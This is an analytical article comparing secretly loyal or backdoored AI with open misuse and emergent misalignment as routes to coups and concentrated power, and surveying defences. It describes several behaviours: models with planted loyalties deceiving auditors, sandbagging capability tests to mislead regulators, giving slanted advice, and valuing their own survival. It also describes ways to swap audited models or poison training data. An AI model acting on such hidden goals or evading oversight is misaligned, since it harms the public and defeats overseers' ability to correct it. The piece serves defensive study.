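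According to Davidson, a president who does all this openly has "no risk of getting caught". Such a president has no secret to expose, but people who can see what he is doing can still stop him. In Venezuela, for example, opponents once jailed the man who later became the country's autocrat.

Even so, the open route has more precedent. Davidson says Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020, after its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. Military coups in mature democracies are very rare. Companies have occasionally helped to stage coups, but these were mostly rich American companies, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", operating in very poor countries. None of these cases involved AI, so they are better evidence of how often people try each route than of how well it would work in future.

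A hidden loyalty also faces a technical obstacle that open misuse largely avoids. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different kinds of military equipment, rather than a company's main model controlling every drone directly. He expects military contractors to review the designs and the armed forces to be on guard already against Chinese spies. A secretly loyal model would have to build its principal's control into these systems without a reviewer noticing, whereas a president could have his control written into the specification.

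A leader may get some loyalty without asking for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that models told they worked for a company's chief executive were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment when the chief executive's bonus was at stake. Nobody had told them to favour him, and their instructions explicitly asked for objectivity. Anyone who read the recommendation without knowing about the bonus could have mistaken it for neutral advice. The experiment concerned a business decision, which is very different from obeying an illegal order, but it suggests that a leader can get slanted advice without tampering with a model's training.

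Exclusive access is the other alternative to concealment. Company leaders have it almost by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get it. But Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that access alone would be enough for a coup. He thinks its most obvious use would be working out how to get openly or secretly loyal systems into the government and the army.

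Without those systems, the plotters would need a force of their own. Forethought imagines a company that has replaced its staff with AI and built a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up this monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He doesn't have to corrupt the state army's machines, but he does need an industrial base that the government has left alone until then, and technology far beyond today's. Of the open routes, this one depends most on speculation about what superintelligent AI could do.

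### Published estimates

Davidson does not say which route is more likely. He told AXRP that company leaders start with better access to AI but have to keep their loyalties secret, while heads of state face a political fight but can conduct it openly. He did think China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders had already completed at least half of the steps.

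He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop the most powerful AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that a leader would do something as egregious as ordering a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. Giving each of these two steps a 40 per cent chance, he had

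0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16 per cent, which he considered to be in the same rough range as 10 per cent.

Both uncertain steps describe a company leader with a secret loyalty, so the calculation fits the hidden route better than the overall figure. Davidson partly noticed this in the interview. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a head of state could also stage a coup and the probabilities of the two routes might need to be added. He gave no separate number for the head of state, so it's unclear from the interview which route he considers more likely. No one else seems to have published separate probabilities either.

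Banerjee called secretly loyal AI "one of the most plausible paths to an AI-enabled coup", though he also thought the problem very tractable. Forethought's note on data poisoning compares a secret loyalty with a password that turns a model into a helpful-only one, which is close to ordinary misuse. It rates the password as "a lot less worrying" but possibly much harder to defend against. This ranks the attacks by how bad they would be, but leaves open how often people would attempt them.

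In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee writes that he would worry less about secret loyalties if no company pulled far ahead of the others and no single attacker compromised them all, because models from different companies could then check each other's work. He doesn't expect this protection to last, since he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead. But a large lead would also make exclusive access to the company's models more valuable to its leaders. It would therefore make both secret loyalties and open misuse more dangerous, which does little to settle which is worse.

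Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, describes a disagreement among specialists in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Among those who worry mainly about people deliberately seizing power, some fear the head of an AI company most and others fear a head of state. Their disagreement is close to one about hidden and open loyalty, since a company leader has more need to hide what he is doing. A grantmaker who commented on the post thought extreme concentration of power was at least as great a risk as a takeover by AI itself, but did not compare the different routes to such concentration.

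### Concentration without a coup

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that gradual changes could make power extremely concentrated, and could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure. If AI did nearly all valuable work, people could no longer put pressure on the powerful by withholding their labour. Governments could fund themselves with revenue from AI companies and have less reason to care about ordinary taxpayers. Rich people could also turn money into labour much faster than they can now, because copying an AI worker is easier than recruiting and managing a human one.

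Hadshar described a possible future United States in which elections continue, but political parties use biased AI systems run by technology companies to help choose candidates those companies like. Voters no longer have jobs and choose whoever offers the best handouts, and many are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In an excerpt published by 80,000 Hours, she said this could leave "a handful of people de facto controlling the political decisions that matter".

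Secret loyalties could play a part in this scenario without anyone planning a coup. Systems that help to choose candidates have a secret loyalty under the broad definition if they favour their makers and nobody has disclosed it, even if the bias arose by accident. The effect would come from thousands of small decisions and might never involve a dramatic order.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats economic concentration as a danger separate from military power grabs. It suggests that companies might buy up scarce minerals or good sites for power stations before others realised how important these were. Each purchase could be legal and public yet give rivals no useful warning.

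When Qureshi asked whether deliberate villains were more worrying than impersonal forces, Hadshar said the distinction confused her a little but that, if she had to choose, deliberate villains worried her more. She expects powerful people to act strategically because they have so much to gain. In her post, she lists the relative importance of deliberate and gradual routes among the questions she wishes people understood better. Her view is therefore a good reason not to ignore gradual concentration, but not a reason to rank it above secret loyalties.

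A more sceptical work, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why people fail to correct it. This is a fair demand, and it also applies to predictions about coups.

Hadshar has an answer for the most extreme cases. Nazi Germany fell to rival powers, and the Soviet Union lost out to competitors that organised their societies differently, but a single power that ruled the world would have no such rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent deal among themselves, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible. Her answer is less convincing for a coup in one country, because that country would still have neighbours.

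### The routes side by side

The entries below are judgements based on these arguments, since no one has measured any of this.

| Route | Accomplices | Technical difficulty | Warning time | Scale | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret loyalty** | Several now, perhaps none once AI does the research | High, because someone must train it, hide it and preserve it | Possibly none | Every institution that uses the model or its successors | Fairly good if someone finds it early and has a clean model |
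| **Singular loyalty** | Officials, legislators and judges who go along with it | Low, once AI can replace the staff | Probably months or years | The institutions that the leader controls | Good while courts and elections still work |
| **Exclusive access** | A few people in the company or government | Low to obtain, very high to use for a coup without loyal systems elsewhere | Short, if the leaders hide what their AI can do | Whatever the leaders can build, hack or influence | Good if others get comparable AI in time |
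| **Gradual concentration** | None who know of a plan | Low, beyond making AI that replaces workers | Long, but people may misread the signs | The whole economy | Poor once people have lost their bargaining power |

The entries on reversibility apply before anyone has taken power. Afterwards the differences shrink, because a ruler whose machines control the country is equally hard to remove whether he got their loyalty openly or secretly. Warning time therefore matters more than the other columns suggest. Opponents who have a year to act can use courts and elections that may be useless a year later.

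The number of accomplices a plot would need may fall even if nobody is plotting. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that Claude's sessions spent around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company has a commercial reason to reduce that wait, even if this leaves fewer people who might witness an improper order. A president who replaces officials with AI also needs fewer accomplices, but his opponents can see the officials leaving.

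### How the ranking can flip

One simple way to compare two routes is to multiply the chance that somebody attempts a coup by the chance that the attempt succeeds:

danger = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumption that attempts to gain open control are five times as common as attempts to use a secret loyalty, because a leader can pursue open control in small steps that each seem defensible.

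| Invented case | Route | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong courts, poor tests for loyalty** | Open | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| | Hidden | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| **Weak courts, good tests for loyalty** | Open | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| | Hidden | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |

The hidden route is twice as dangerous in the first case, but the open route is 15 times as dangerous in the second. When open attempts are five times as common as hidden ones, the hidden route is more dangerous only if a hidden attempt is more than five times as likely to succeed.

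For now, a plot that relies on a secret loyalty probably has a low chance of success, because nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty and AI companies still have many people who might notice someone trying to create one. The claim that secret loyalties are the greater danger therefore applies mainly to a future in which AI does most AI research. It is also more plausible for countries with strong institutions, because a plotter has more reason to hide if courts and legislators would stop an open attempt. A leader who already controls them gains much less from concealment.

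The calculation treats every success as equally bad, although a coup in a country with the most advanced AI could affect the whole world. It also keeps the number of attempts fixed, but a plotter would presumably choose the route that seemed more likely to work. Better tests for secret loyalties might lead some company leaders to seek influence openly instead, and firmer courts might lead a president to hide what he is doing.

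### How the routes combine

A plotter could also use one of these routes to set up another. An executive with exclusive access to a capable helpful-only model could tell it to insert a secret loyalty into the next model. Forethought considers the most significant combination the one Reeves used in its fictional scenario, in which AI researchers who openly obey a leader build systems that secretly obey the same leader.

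Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some executive gets exclusive access. Suppose also that the chance of a secret loyalty is 40 per cent if he does and 5 per cent if he doesn't. The overall chance is then

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155,

or 15.5 per cent. Preventing exclusive access would reduce it to 5 per cent, even if tests for loyalty were no better than before. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a comparison that treats the routes as rivals can mislead. A secret loyalty may be the final danger while exclusive access is the easier thing to prevent.

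A secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. A loyal model could use its full abilities for its principal and do only slightly worse work for everyone else, so that the principal's competitors believed they had the same tool. According to Forethought, the principal could also tell the model to underperform on capability tests. Regulators would then underestimate what the model could do.

A head of state might later use an AI's hidden loyalty to gain open control. Suppose that officials are deciding whether military robots should obey him in a dispute over the law, and that they rely on an AI adviser secretly loyal to him. The adviser could overstate the danger of slow decisions in wartime and make the objections seem weak, without ever proposing a coup. If the officials then approved the arrangement, he could command the robots openly. Someone might still discover what the adviser had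 done, but by then the head of state could have enough force to survive the scandal.

Measures against one route can also make the other easier. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-intentioned company might secretly make its systems loyal to itself, so that it could switch them off if a government tried to use them to seize power. Tests that exposed this loyalty would remove a check on the government, while closer government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Her concern about shifting power from one group to another is reasonable, but the example is a poor argument for tolerating hidden loyalties. A company that can secretly disable a country's army has a great deal of power over that country, and its next chief executive might have worse intentions.

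## How does it compare with AI that develops hidden goals by itself?

An AI model could also end up with a hidden goal that nobody planted. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, if a model fails whenever it is switched off partway through a task, training on thousands of tasks might lead it to value staying on for its own sake. It might then hide this from developers who would retrain it. Researchers call a model misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, and they were studying this danger long before anyone wrote about secret loyalties.

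*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares the two dangers by where a goal came from and, separately, by what the goal is. This gives four cases.

| | The goal is loyalty to somebody | The goal is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody planted it** | An employee tampers with post-training data so that the model serves him. | An extremist poisons pretraining data so that the model adopts his ideology. |
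| **It emerged in training** | A badly designed reward leaves the model devoted to the company's chief executive. | The model comes to value its own survival. |

According to the essay, most planted goals will probably be loyalties and most emergent ones will be something else. Few people both hold a deeply unpopular ideology and have access to a company's training pipeline, whereas most employees have some self-interest. An extremist would also have to put his whole outlook into the model, including values he may not fully understand, while a loyal model can ask its principal what he wants. This argument is convincing for insiders but less so for the poisoning of public data, which anyone can attempt.

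### Loyalty that nobody planned

A loyalty could arise by accident in several ways. A model can already identify the company that made it, so serving its makers is a fairly simple goal for it to acquire. Its training data also describes many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. And if answers that suit the chief executive tend to score well in training, the model may learn to please the executive instead of learning what the scores were meant to reward.

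Nobody plans an accidental loyalty, so a chief executive who discovered one might report it and pay to fix it. But the essay suggests that "probably at least two" heads of AI companies would instead side with a model that turned out to be loyal to them, though it gives no evidence for the number.

If models often became loyal to famous people by accident, finding such a loyalty would not be strong evidence that the person had planted it, and anyone who had planted one could blame an accident. This excuse would be more plausible the more prominent the person was in the training data. It would be weak for an obscure engineer, or for a loyalty that seemed designed to escape notice. Unfortunately, the company leaders whom Forethought suspects most also have the most plausible innocent explanation.

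### A thinking opponent

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five reasons why secret loyalties are "structurally easier" to defend against than misalignment. All five depend on a person having instilled the loyalty. That person has to get into the training pipeline, may leave traces there, and can fear punishment. Tighter access controls might keep that person out, but they don't stop ordinary training from producing a hidden goal.

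However, an attacker can plan around a developer's tests, which a training process can't do. He may find out which tests the developer will run and keep adjusting his model until it passes them. He can also prepare the attack on computers that the company doesn't control. A misaligned model might also study the defences once it was capable enough, but it wouldn't have this head start. Banerjee at one point calls defending against secret loyalties "strictly easier", which is too strong, because an intelligent attacker makes at least part of the job harder.

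### Copying the attack

Banerjee suggests that a method for planting a loyalty may come with a method for detecting it. Defenders might find traces by copying the attack. He also points out that the attacker will want to know whether the attack worked, so some test must be able to reveal the loyalty. He makes only the weak claim that a planting method could come with a detection method, not that it is likely to.

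A test that works for the attacker won't necessarily work for anyone else. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues described a signature backdoor that only someone with the secret key can efficiently find by querying the model.

Defenders can also experiment with emergent goals, because a developer controls the training process that produces them and can run smaller versions to see what goes wrong. Being able to copy an attack is useful for studying secret loyalties, but it gives defenders less of an advantage there, compared with misalignment, than Banerjee suggests.

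### Watching the people who give the orders

An attacker who uses an automated AI researcher has to tell it what to do, so Banerjee concludes that a company only needs to monitor what people write to its AI systems. Those messages will be close to ordinary language and must be specific enough to direct the attack. The work of a superhuman AI may be much harder to understand, particularly if the AI is trying to hide something.

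A company's leader may control the logs. He could demand a system that keeps none, or choose who reads them. Banerjee's proposal is therefore weakest against company leaders, whom he ranks among the most likely attackers.

Some attacks also involve no such message. An outsider who poisons public text never talks to the company's AI, and an engineer may be able to plant a narrow loyalty by hand. A loyal model that helps train its successors can pass on the loyalty without a new order. Monitoring messages still seems worthwhile against a spy or a rogue engineer, who would probably need the AI's help and could not easily switch off the monitoring.

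### Checking one company's model against another's

A secret loyalty exists only where somebody has planted it, and Banerjee thinks one principal is unlikely to do that at every leading company. A government that suspected one model could therefore give the same work to Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT and look for discrepancies. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three, because aligning a model could be equally hard for everyone. Banerjee allows for a middle case, in which alignment is hard but one company solves it and others don't.

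Suppose that each of three companies has a 5 per cent chance of having a compromised model, and that the three chances are independent. The chance that all three are compromised is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent,

while the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or 14.3 per cent.

The table compares this with a danger that has the same 5 per cent chance at each company but always affects either all of them or none. Misalignment would roughly follow this pattern if alignment turned out to be either easy for everyone or too hard for everyone.

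| Compromised models | Independent chances | All or none |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one** | 14.3% | 5% |
| **At least two** | 0.7% | 5% |
| **All three** | 0.0125% | 5% |

If the risk at each company is independent, it is more likely that at least one model is compromised. With ten companies instead of three, the chance would be about 40 per cent. Having more companies could therefore help a plotter who needs only one loyal model in the right place.

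Independence between models helps only if users compare them. Someone who relies on a single model has a 5 per cent chance of relying on a compromised one. Someone who follows the majority of three has at most a 0.7 per cent chance of being outvoted by compromised models, because two compromised models might serve different principals and disagree. If the models fail together, comparing them doesn't reduce the risk.

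The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of a single event compromising all three companies, the chance of total compromise would rise to just over 1 per cent, about 80 times the original figure. Such an event is easy to imagine, since Banerjee himself expects states to have insiders at the leading companies. These companies also collect much of the same public text. As Kwon notes, the Phantom Transfer attack works across model families, so models from different companies can pick up the same bias from the same data.

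A big lead by one company would cause a different problem. Its competitors' models might not be good enough to check its work, and the government might have nothing better to compare it with. Banerjee, who expects such a lead, admits that checking models against each other is no "silver bullet".

Honest models also often give different answers, so a discrepancy would usually have an innocent cause. A narrow loyalty might produce no discrepancy unless the shared task activated it. The comparison is most useful for important work that several models can do equally well, such as reviewing the code for a military system.

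### Catching the attacker

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can fire a researcher who planted a loyalty, prosecutors can charge him, and other companies can refuse to hire him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. But catching a model that became misaligned by itself doesn't remove the conditions that produced it, so the next training run might go wrong in the same way.

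This works only if investigators find the right person. A model's loyalty to a chief executive might have been caused by him, by an employee who wanted to please him, or by a rival trying to frame him, or it might be an accident. Even identifying the culprit may not help much if that person runs the company. Banerjee concedes that the argument is weaker for states, because their hackers are hard to shut out of a network or prosecute.

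Other companies would also have to hear about the case, since an employee who left one company quietly could otherwise try again at another. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats.

Retraining may not solve the problem either. If the loyal model helped build other models, the company would have to check those too. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* speculates that removing a broad loyalty could leave a model more responsive to any distant party able to offer it rewards. No experiment seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to start again from an older model instead of trying to train the loyalty away.

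### Listing the suspects

Banerjee's last reason is that defenders can list the plausible principals but not every goal that might emerge from training. An auditor testing a model for loyalty to a particular minister, for example, at least knows what to look for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise calls the specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold" in its abstract.

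With a list, an auditor could run some unusual tests. For example, they could fine-tune a copy of the model on text claiming that AIs secretly loyal to a certain person have some distinctive trait, then see whether the copy starts to show it. If it does, the model may have identified itself as one of the AIs described. The essay on schemer motivations mentions this idea but warns that this and other obvious tests might not work, because a competent attacker would have prepared for them.

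Testing by name also takes a lot of resources, and a positive result can mislead, as Lamerton and Roger found when an untrained model gave answers that looked loyal. The principal may not be on the list, since an attacker could make the model loyal to a relative, a front company or whoever holds a certain office. Even so, this seems the best of the five reasons, because an incomplete list of suspects is a much better starting point than no list, and testing for one principal doesn't require knowing how the loyalty got into the model.

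Banerjee's overall claim is probably right for rogue engineers and most outsiders, who have to work around defences they don't control. It is doubtful for company leaders. Developers who worry about misalignment can usually assume that the people running the company want to find it, but those same people may be responsible for a secret loyalty.

### What a loyal AI does differently

Writers on misalignment often imagine an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody shares its goal, so it has to deceive people or pay them to help. A secretly loyal AI has a powerful ally from the start. If its principal is a chief executive, he can approve a reorganisation or contract it suggests and protect it from an investigation. Other models may also be loyal to him.

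A secretly loyal AI might be dangerous while much less capable than a misaligned AI would need to be, because it may only have to help someone who already has money, authority and access to weapons. A misaligned AI whose goal was to make paperclips, for example, would have to acquire these itself.

A secretly loyal AI depends on its principal, the person it serves. His wishes can change, so the AI has to keep learning what they are and recognise him when he gives orders. Auditors could therefore try to expose it by impersonating him. An AI that developed its own goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't have to wait for instructions, so auditors have nobody to impersonate.

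The principal's wishes also limit what the model can do. He presumably wants to stay alive, and he cares about his family, his friends and his reputation. Killing everyone would destroy nearly all of that. He may have moral objections to some methods, and a model that served his interests would respect them. Even a ruthless principal would rule out many plans that an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would accept.

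These limits make human extinction less likely, but they offer little protection against tyranny. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough note, argues that a takeover by a person could plausibly be worse than one by an AI, partly because Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. The argument depends heavily on what the AI would be like, and a system that had hidden its goals in order to seize power might not be as kind as today's chatbots. But a person who secretly corrupts an AI to seize power is probably not a random human either, and that person's conscience may do little to restrain the AI.

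It is also unclear what serving someone's interests means. If the principal orders his model to stop a plan that it predicts would make him president, should it obey the order or pursue his ambition? A model might also have to choose between what he wants now and what he wanted when he had it trained. An attacker could try to settle such questions in advance, so a planted goal might be clearer than one that emerged by accident. But he can't foresee every conflict, and he may not be sure what he wants.

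### The attacker's alignment problem

To plant a secret loyalty, an attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because he must give a model a particular goal. If alignment is very hard, many attempts will fail.

A failed attempt to make a model secretly loyal may still leave the model dangerous. The attacker wins only if the model has the goal he intended, but the defenders lose if it has any dangerous hidden goal, so both sides can lose. For example, the attacker might believe that a model is loyal, hand it control of an army, and then discover that it has a different goal.

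The plotter is also poorly equipped to prevent this. An honest developer can ask colleagues, competitors and outside experts to examine a model, but a plotter can't ask them to confirm that it is loyal to him. He may have to rely on other AI systems, which could be misaligned in the same way. If he has taught the model to deceive auditors, he will find it harder to discover its real goals.

A commenter on the essay about schemer motivations describes a case that involves both dangers. A misaligned model might make a deal with a chief executive and serve him for as long as doing so helped its own goals. It would look secretly loyal to an outsider, although nobody had planted a loyalty and the model had no lasting preference for him. The chief executive might not realise that the arrangement was temporary.

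The difficulty of alignment therefore affects the balance between the two dangers. If alignment is easy, developers can mostly avoid emergent goals, but attackers can also make an AI do what they want. If it is hard, a misaligned AI is more likely to take power than a loyal one. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives its team members' estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, which range from 2 to 20 per cent if AI itself doesn't take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the overall range would be 1.4 to 14 per cent. These estimates cover dictatorship by any use of AI, not only through secret loyalties.

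Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, concludes that measures that discourage secret loyalties may also make an AI takeover less likely. Someone who hands power to AI systems they believe are loyal gives those systems an opportunity to take it if the systems are in fact misaligned.

The essay that reports his argument is less hopeful, and suggests that many attackers would accept a 90 per cent risk of an AI takeover in return for a 10 per cent chance of a superintelligence loyal to them. A purely calculating attacker would take that bet only if he valued winning more than nine times as much as what he would lose. His losses might include his life, so it is hard to believe that many executives would knowingly take the bet, and the essay offers no evidence that they would.

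But an attacker doesn't have to be that reckless, because he may misjudge the odds. A misaligned model that was good at hiding it would seem loyal to him, so he might put the risk at 5 per cent when it was really 90. Finnveden's argument still holds, since preventing the attempt would also prevent the handover. But because the attacker could underestimate the danger of an AI takeover, defenders can't count on it to deter him.

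## What could companies and governments do to prevent it?

Some attackers will accept or misjudge the risk of failure, so defenders have to make secret loyalties hard to plant. An AI company controls most of what it needs to do this, including its training data, its stored weights and the permissions of its staff. Outsiders matter most when the suspect runs the company, or when an army or a ministry will use the model.

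### Plans A, B and C

Davidson sorts AI companies' security into three levels, which he calls Plans A, B and C. The level depends on whether a company can stop people from swapping its deployed models, whether it audits those models, and whether it keeps a tamper-proof record of all their training data.

| | Prevents swaps | Audits models | Records all training data | Main attack left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
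| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poisoned data that looks innocent |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No | Poisoned data that nobody recorded |
| **Plan C** | No | Yes | No | Replacing the audited model with a loyal one |

Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, where an attacker can replace the audited model or its system prompt with a loyal one and doesn't have to poison anything. Davidson says preventing a swap is purely a security problem, so machine-learning research can't fix it. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since software companies already know how to compare programs' fingerprints and restrict who can deploy them.

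Under Plan B, the attacker has to change the model during training and get it past the auditors. A password is a good choice for him because the auditors are unlikely to guess it. Davidson suggests researching whether defenders could plant several passwords of their own and then train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it would also ignore the attacker's. He expects Plan B to prove inadequate in the end.

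Plan A lets a company filter its data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd. Lamerton and Roger's experiments support putting it first, since searching the training data revealed more than talking to the models did. Data that looks harmless would still be a problem. Davidson worries especially about data that someone creates partway through a training run, using access to the unfinished model. Banerjee and Aarne propose recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, because subliminal learning works best when a model learns from its own output.

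Keeping the training data takes much less storage than saving the model at every training step. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up about 400 terabytes, while saving a trillion-weight model at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Making sure that nothing gets into training without a record is more difficult than storing the data.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A by the time a catastrophic attack is possible, because AI will have sped up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives in the next few years, he considers Plan B more likely. His optimism about Plan A depends on the AI systems being trustworthy. If they build the record-keeping software, somebody has to check that a secretly loyal model didn't help write it.

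### Approvals and records

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to a training dataset or a data filter, and any decision to deploy a new model. Someone independent would then check that the deployed model matches the approved one. The company would log who approved the model, which tests they ran and how they expected it to behave.

A rule that requires several signatures is weaker if the person seeking them can choose whom to ask. Suppose a dishonest engineer needs three signatures to make a change, and each colleague has a 20 per cent chance of signing without looking. If three particular people must sign, the chance that they all do so without looking is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If any three out of five will do, the chance rises to about 5.8 per cent, because he can ask all five. A company might choose the second rule so that work can continue when someone is on holiday,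 without noticing that it makes this failure about seven times more likely. These figures are invented and assume that the colleagues decide independently, which they won't if they all ask the same AI model whether the change looks safe.

A company can measure how carefully its approvers read proposals. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. To test whether approvers would catch a secret loyalty, a company might include a proposal to add data that subtly favours an invented executive. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to publish a list of decisions they will always leave to people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally.

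A tamper-proof log makes it hard to rewrite history afterwards. One common design gives every entry a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If somebody outside the company holds a recent fingerprint, the company can't quietly replace the log. Banerjee and Aarne also mention drives that let a computer write data once and never alter it.

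Such a log proves that an entry hasn't changed, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. An engineer could train a model on an unlisted file without altering any entry. The training system therefore has to reject any data that has no entry, and people other than the engineer have to control that system.

For similar reasons, Forethought wants separate teams to handle separate stages of development, with humans in charge of each stage even after AI could do all the work. This would keep some of the human witnesses that automation would otherwise remove, though they would need enough time and technical knowledge to understand what they were approving.

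### Controls that bind executives

These measures do little against a chief executive who can exempt himself from them. Company leaders are unusually well placed to plant a loyalty, as Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance" for everyone who can access the training pipeline, including executives. Under zero trust, a system checks each request on its merits, regardless of who makes it.

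Even if a company's software restricts its chief executive like everyone else, he can fire the person who runs it. A control therefore binds him only if somebody he can't dismiss operates part of it. For example, an independent board committee could hold one of the keys needed to change a deployed model, and an outside auditor could keep a copy of the model's fingerprint. Removing an executive's own access to datasets and weights would disrupt the company very little, since he rarely needs it for his job.

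Helpful-only models need particular attention, because one could do the technical work of planting a loyalty. Forethought suggests that staff should use them only through a system that logs each request, or with several people's permission. A company could also avoid making such models, but this is hard because researchers fine-tune models all the time, and any fine-tuning can produce a model that ignores the original rules. Forethought admits that this problem needs more research.

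Forethought also recommends that companies test all their safeguards together. A red team, which is a group that plays the attacker, would try to get hold of a helpful-only model and insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. Because Forethought's list of suspects includes chief executives, at least one exercise should give the red team a chief executive's permissions and let it issue orders in that person's name. This would show whether employees would question such an order, which a test of the software alone can't do.

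### The rules that companies publish

Companies can also write rules for the models themselves. Forethought wants model specs to say that AI systems must follow the law and must not help with coups. It also wants AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty, and it wants the ban on secret loyalties to be explicit because inserting one may not be illegal.

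Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It treats concealment as one sign that a bid for power is illegitimate. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to pursue only the goals their instructions give them and not to adopt others, such as making money for OpenAI.

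A secretly loyal model would break the rules in either document. But these documents describe the model a company says it wants, and readers can't check whether the company trained the model that way. Banerjee and Aarne want a technical method for proving to users that a model was trained on a particular spec, and for proving which model they are talking to and what system prompt it has. Such proof would expose a company that published one set of rules and used another, but not an engineer who left the rules alone and poisoned the other training data.

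Forethought also recommends letting several independent groups read the full rules for military models and models that do AI research, and giving the public a redacted version. If a military robot's rules included a singular loyalty, somebody who could object would then be able to see it. Inside the company, many employees should be able to read the rules, even if only a few can edit them.

### Would a model refuse its own maker?

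A company that trains a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing. Its leaders may already have a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. The rule in Anthropic's constitution therefore holds only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise to train Claude to follow it.

The rule can still hinder an executive. If every model his staff use would refuse to plant a loyalty, he first has to obtain one that wouldn't. He would have to ask people to train it, get permission to use an existing one, or break into a system, and each of these creates records and possible witnesses. In the Project Prometheus story, Reeves gave a single order to an obedient AI workforce. If it had refused, he might have had to go back to the human researchers he had replaced.

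A rule protects best if the company adopts it early, before anyone has a reason to remove it and while human engineers still do enough of the training to notice a change. If the rule is already in place, an executive who asks to remove it five years later has to explain why.

The rule also conflicts with legitimate research. Lamerton and Roger trained loyalties into models so that others could learn to detect them, and a model that refused all such work couldn't help them. A company that wants AI to assist with this research has to make an exception, and a plotter could claim that his project qualifies. Requiring outside approval for each exception would help, as would limiting such experiments to small models that the company never deploys.

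A model may also fail to detect that it is helping with misuse. Forethought points out that some misuse looks like ordinary legal activity and can be spotted only across many sessions. It wants companies to log requests and review patterns over time, taking into account the user's role and duties. Reviewers would then notice an engineer who works on advertising but keeps asking about the training data for a military model, even if each request looked harmless.

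Companies can also monitor models during use and restrict what the models can do, which limits the damage from an undetected loyalty.

### Several suppliers and independent tests

A government that buys AI can protect itself without access to the developer's training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from all three of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and having employees use each company's models to check the work of the others. Forethought makes the same recommendation for the military, and adds that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

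Dividing an order among suppliers isn't enough by itself to prevent a coup. If an army buys equal shares of its robots from four companies and one company's robots have a secret loyalty, a quarter of the force is compromised. Davidson thought 10 per cent might be enough for a coup if the other robots did nothing. To keep each supplier's share below that, the army would need at least 11 companies, far more than can build leading models. It would do better to decide in advance what the other robots should do when some begin acting illegally, and who can order them to intervene.

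Governments should also get their tests from someone other than the company that made the model, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends. Otherwise an insider at that company may be able to corrupt both the model and the tests. A separate testing firm is safer, but only if it doesn't rely on the same company's AI to write the questions and grade the answers. Automated audits now use language models for both jobs, so a government would have to ask the firm which models it uses.

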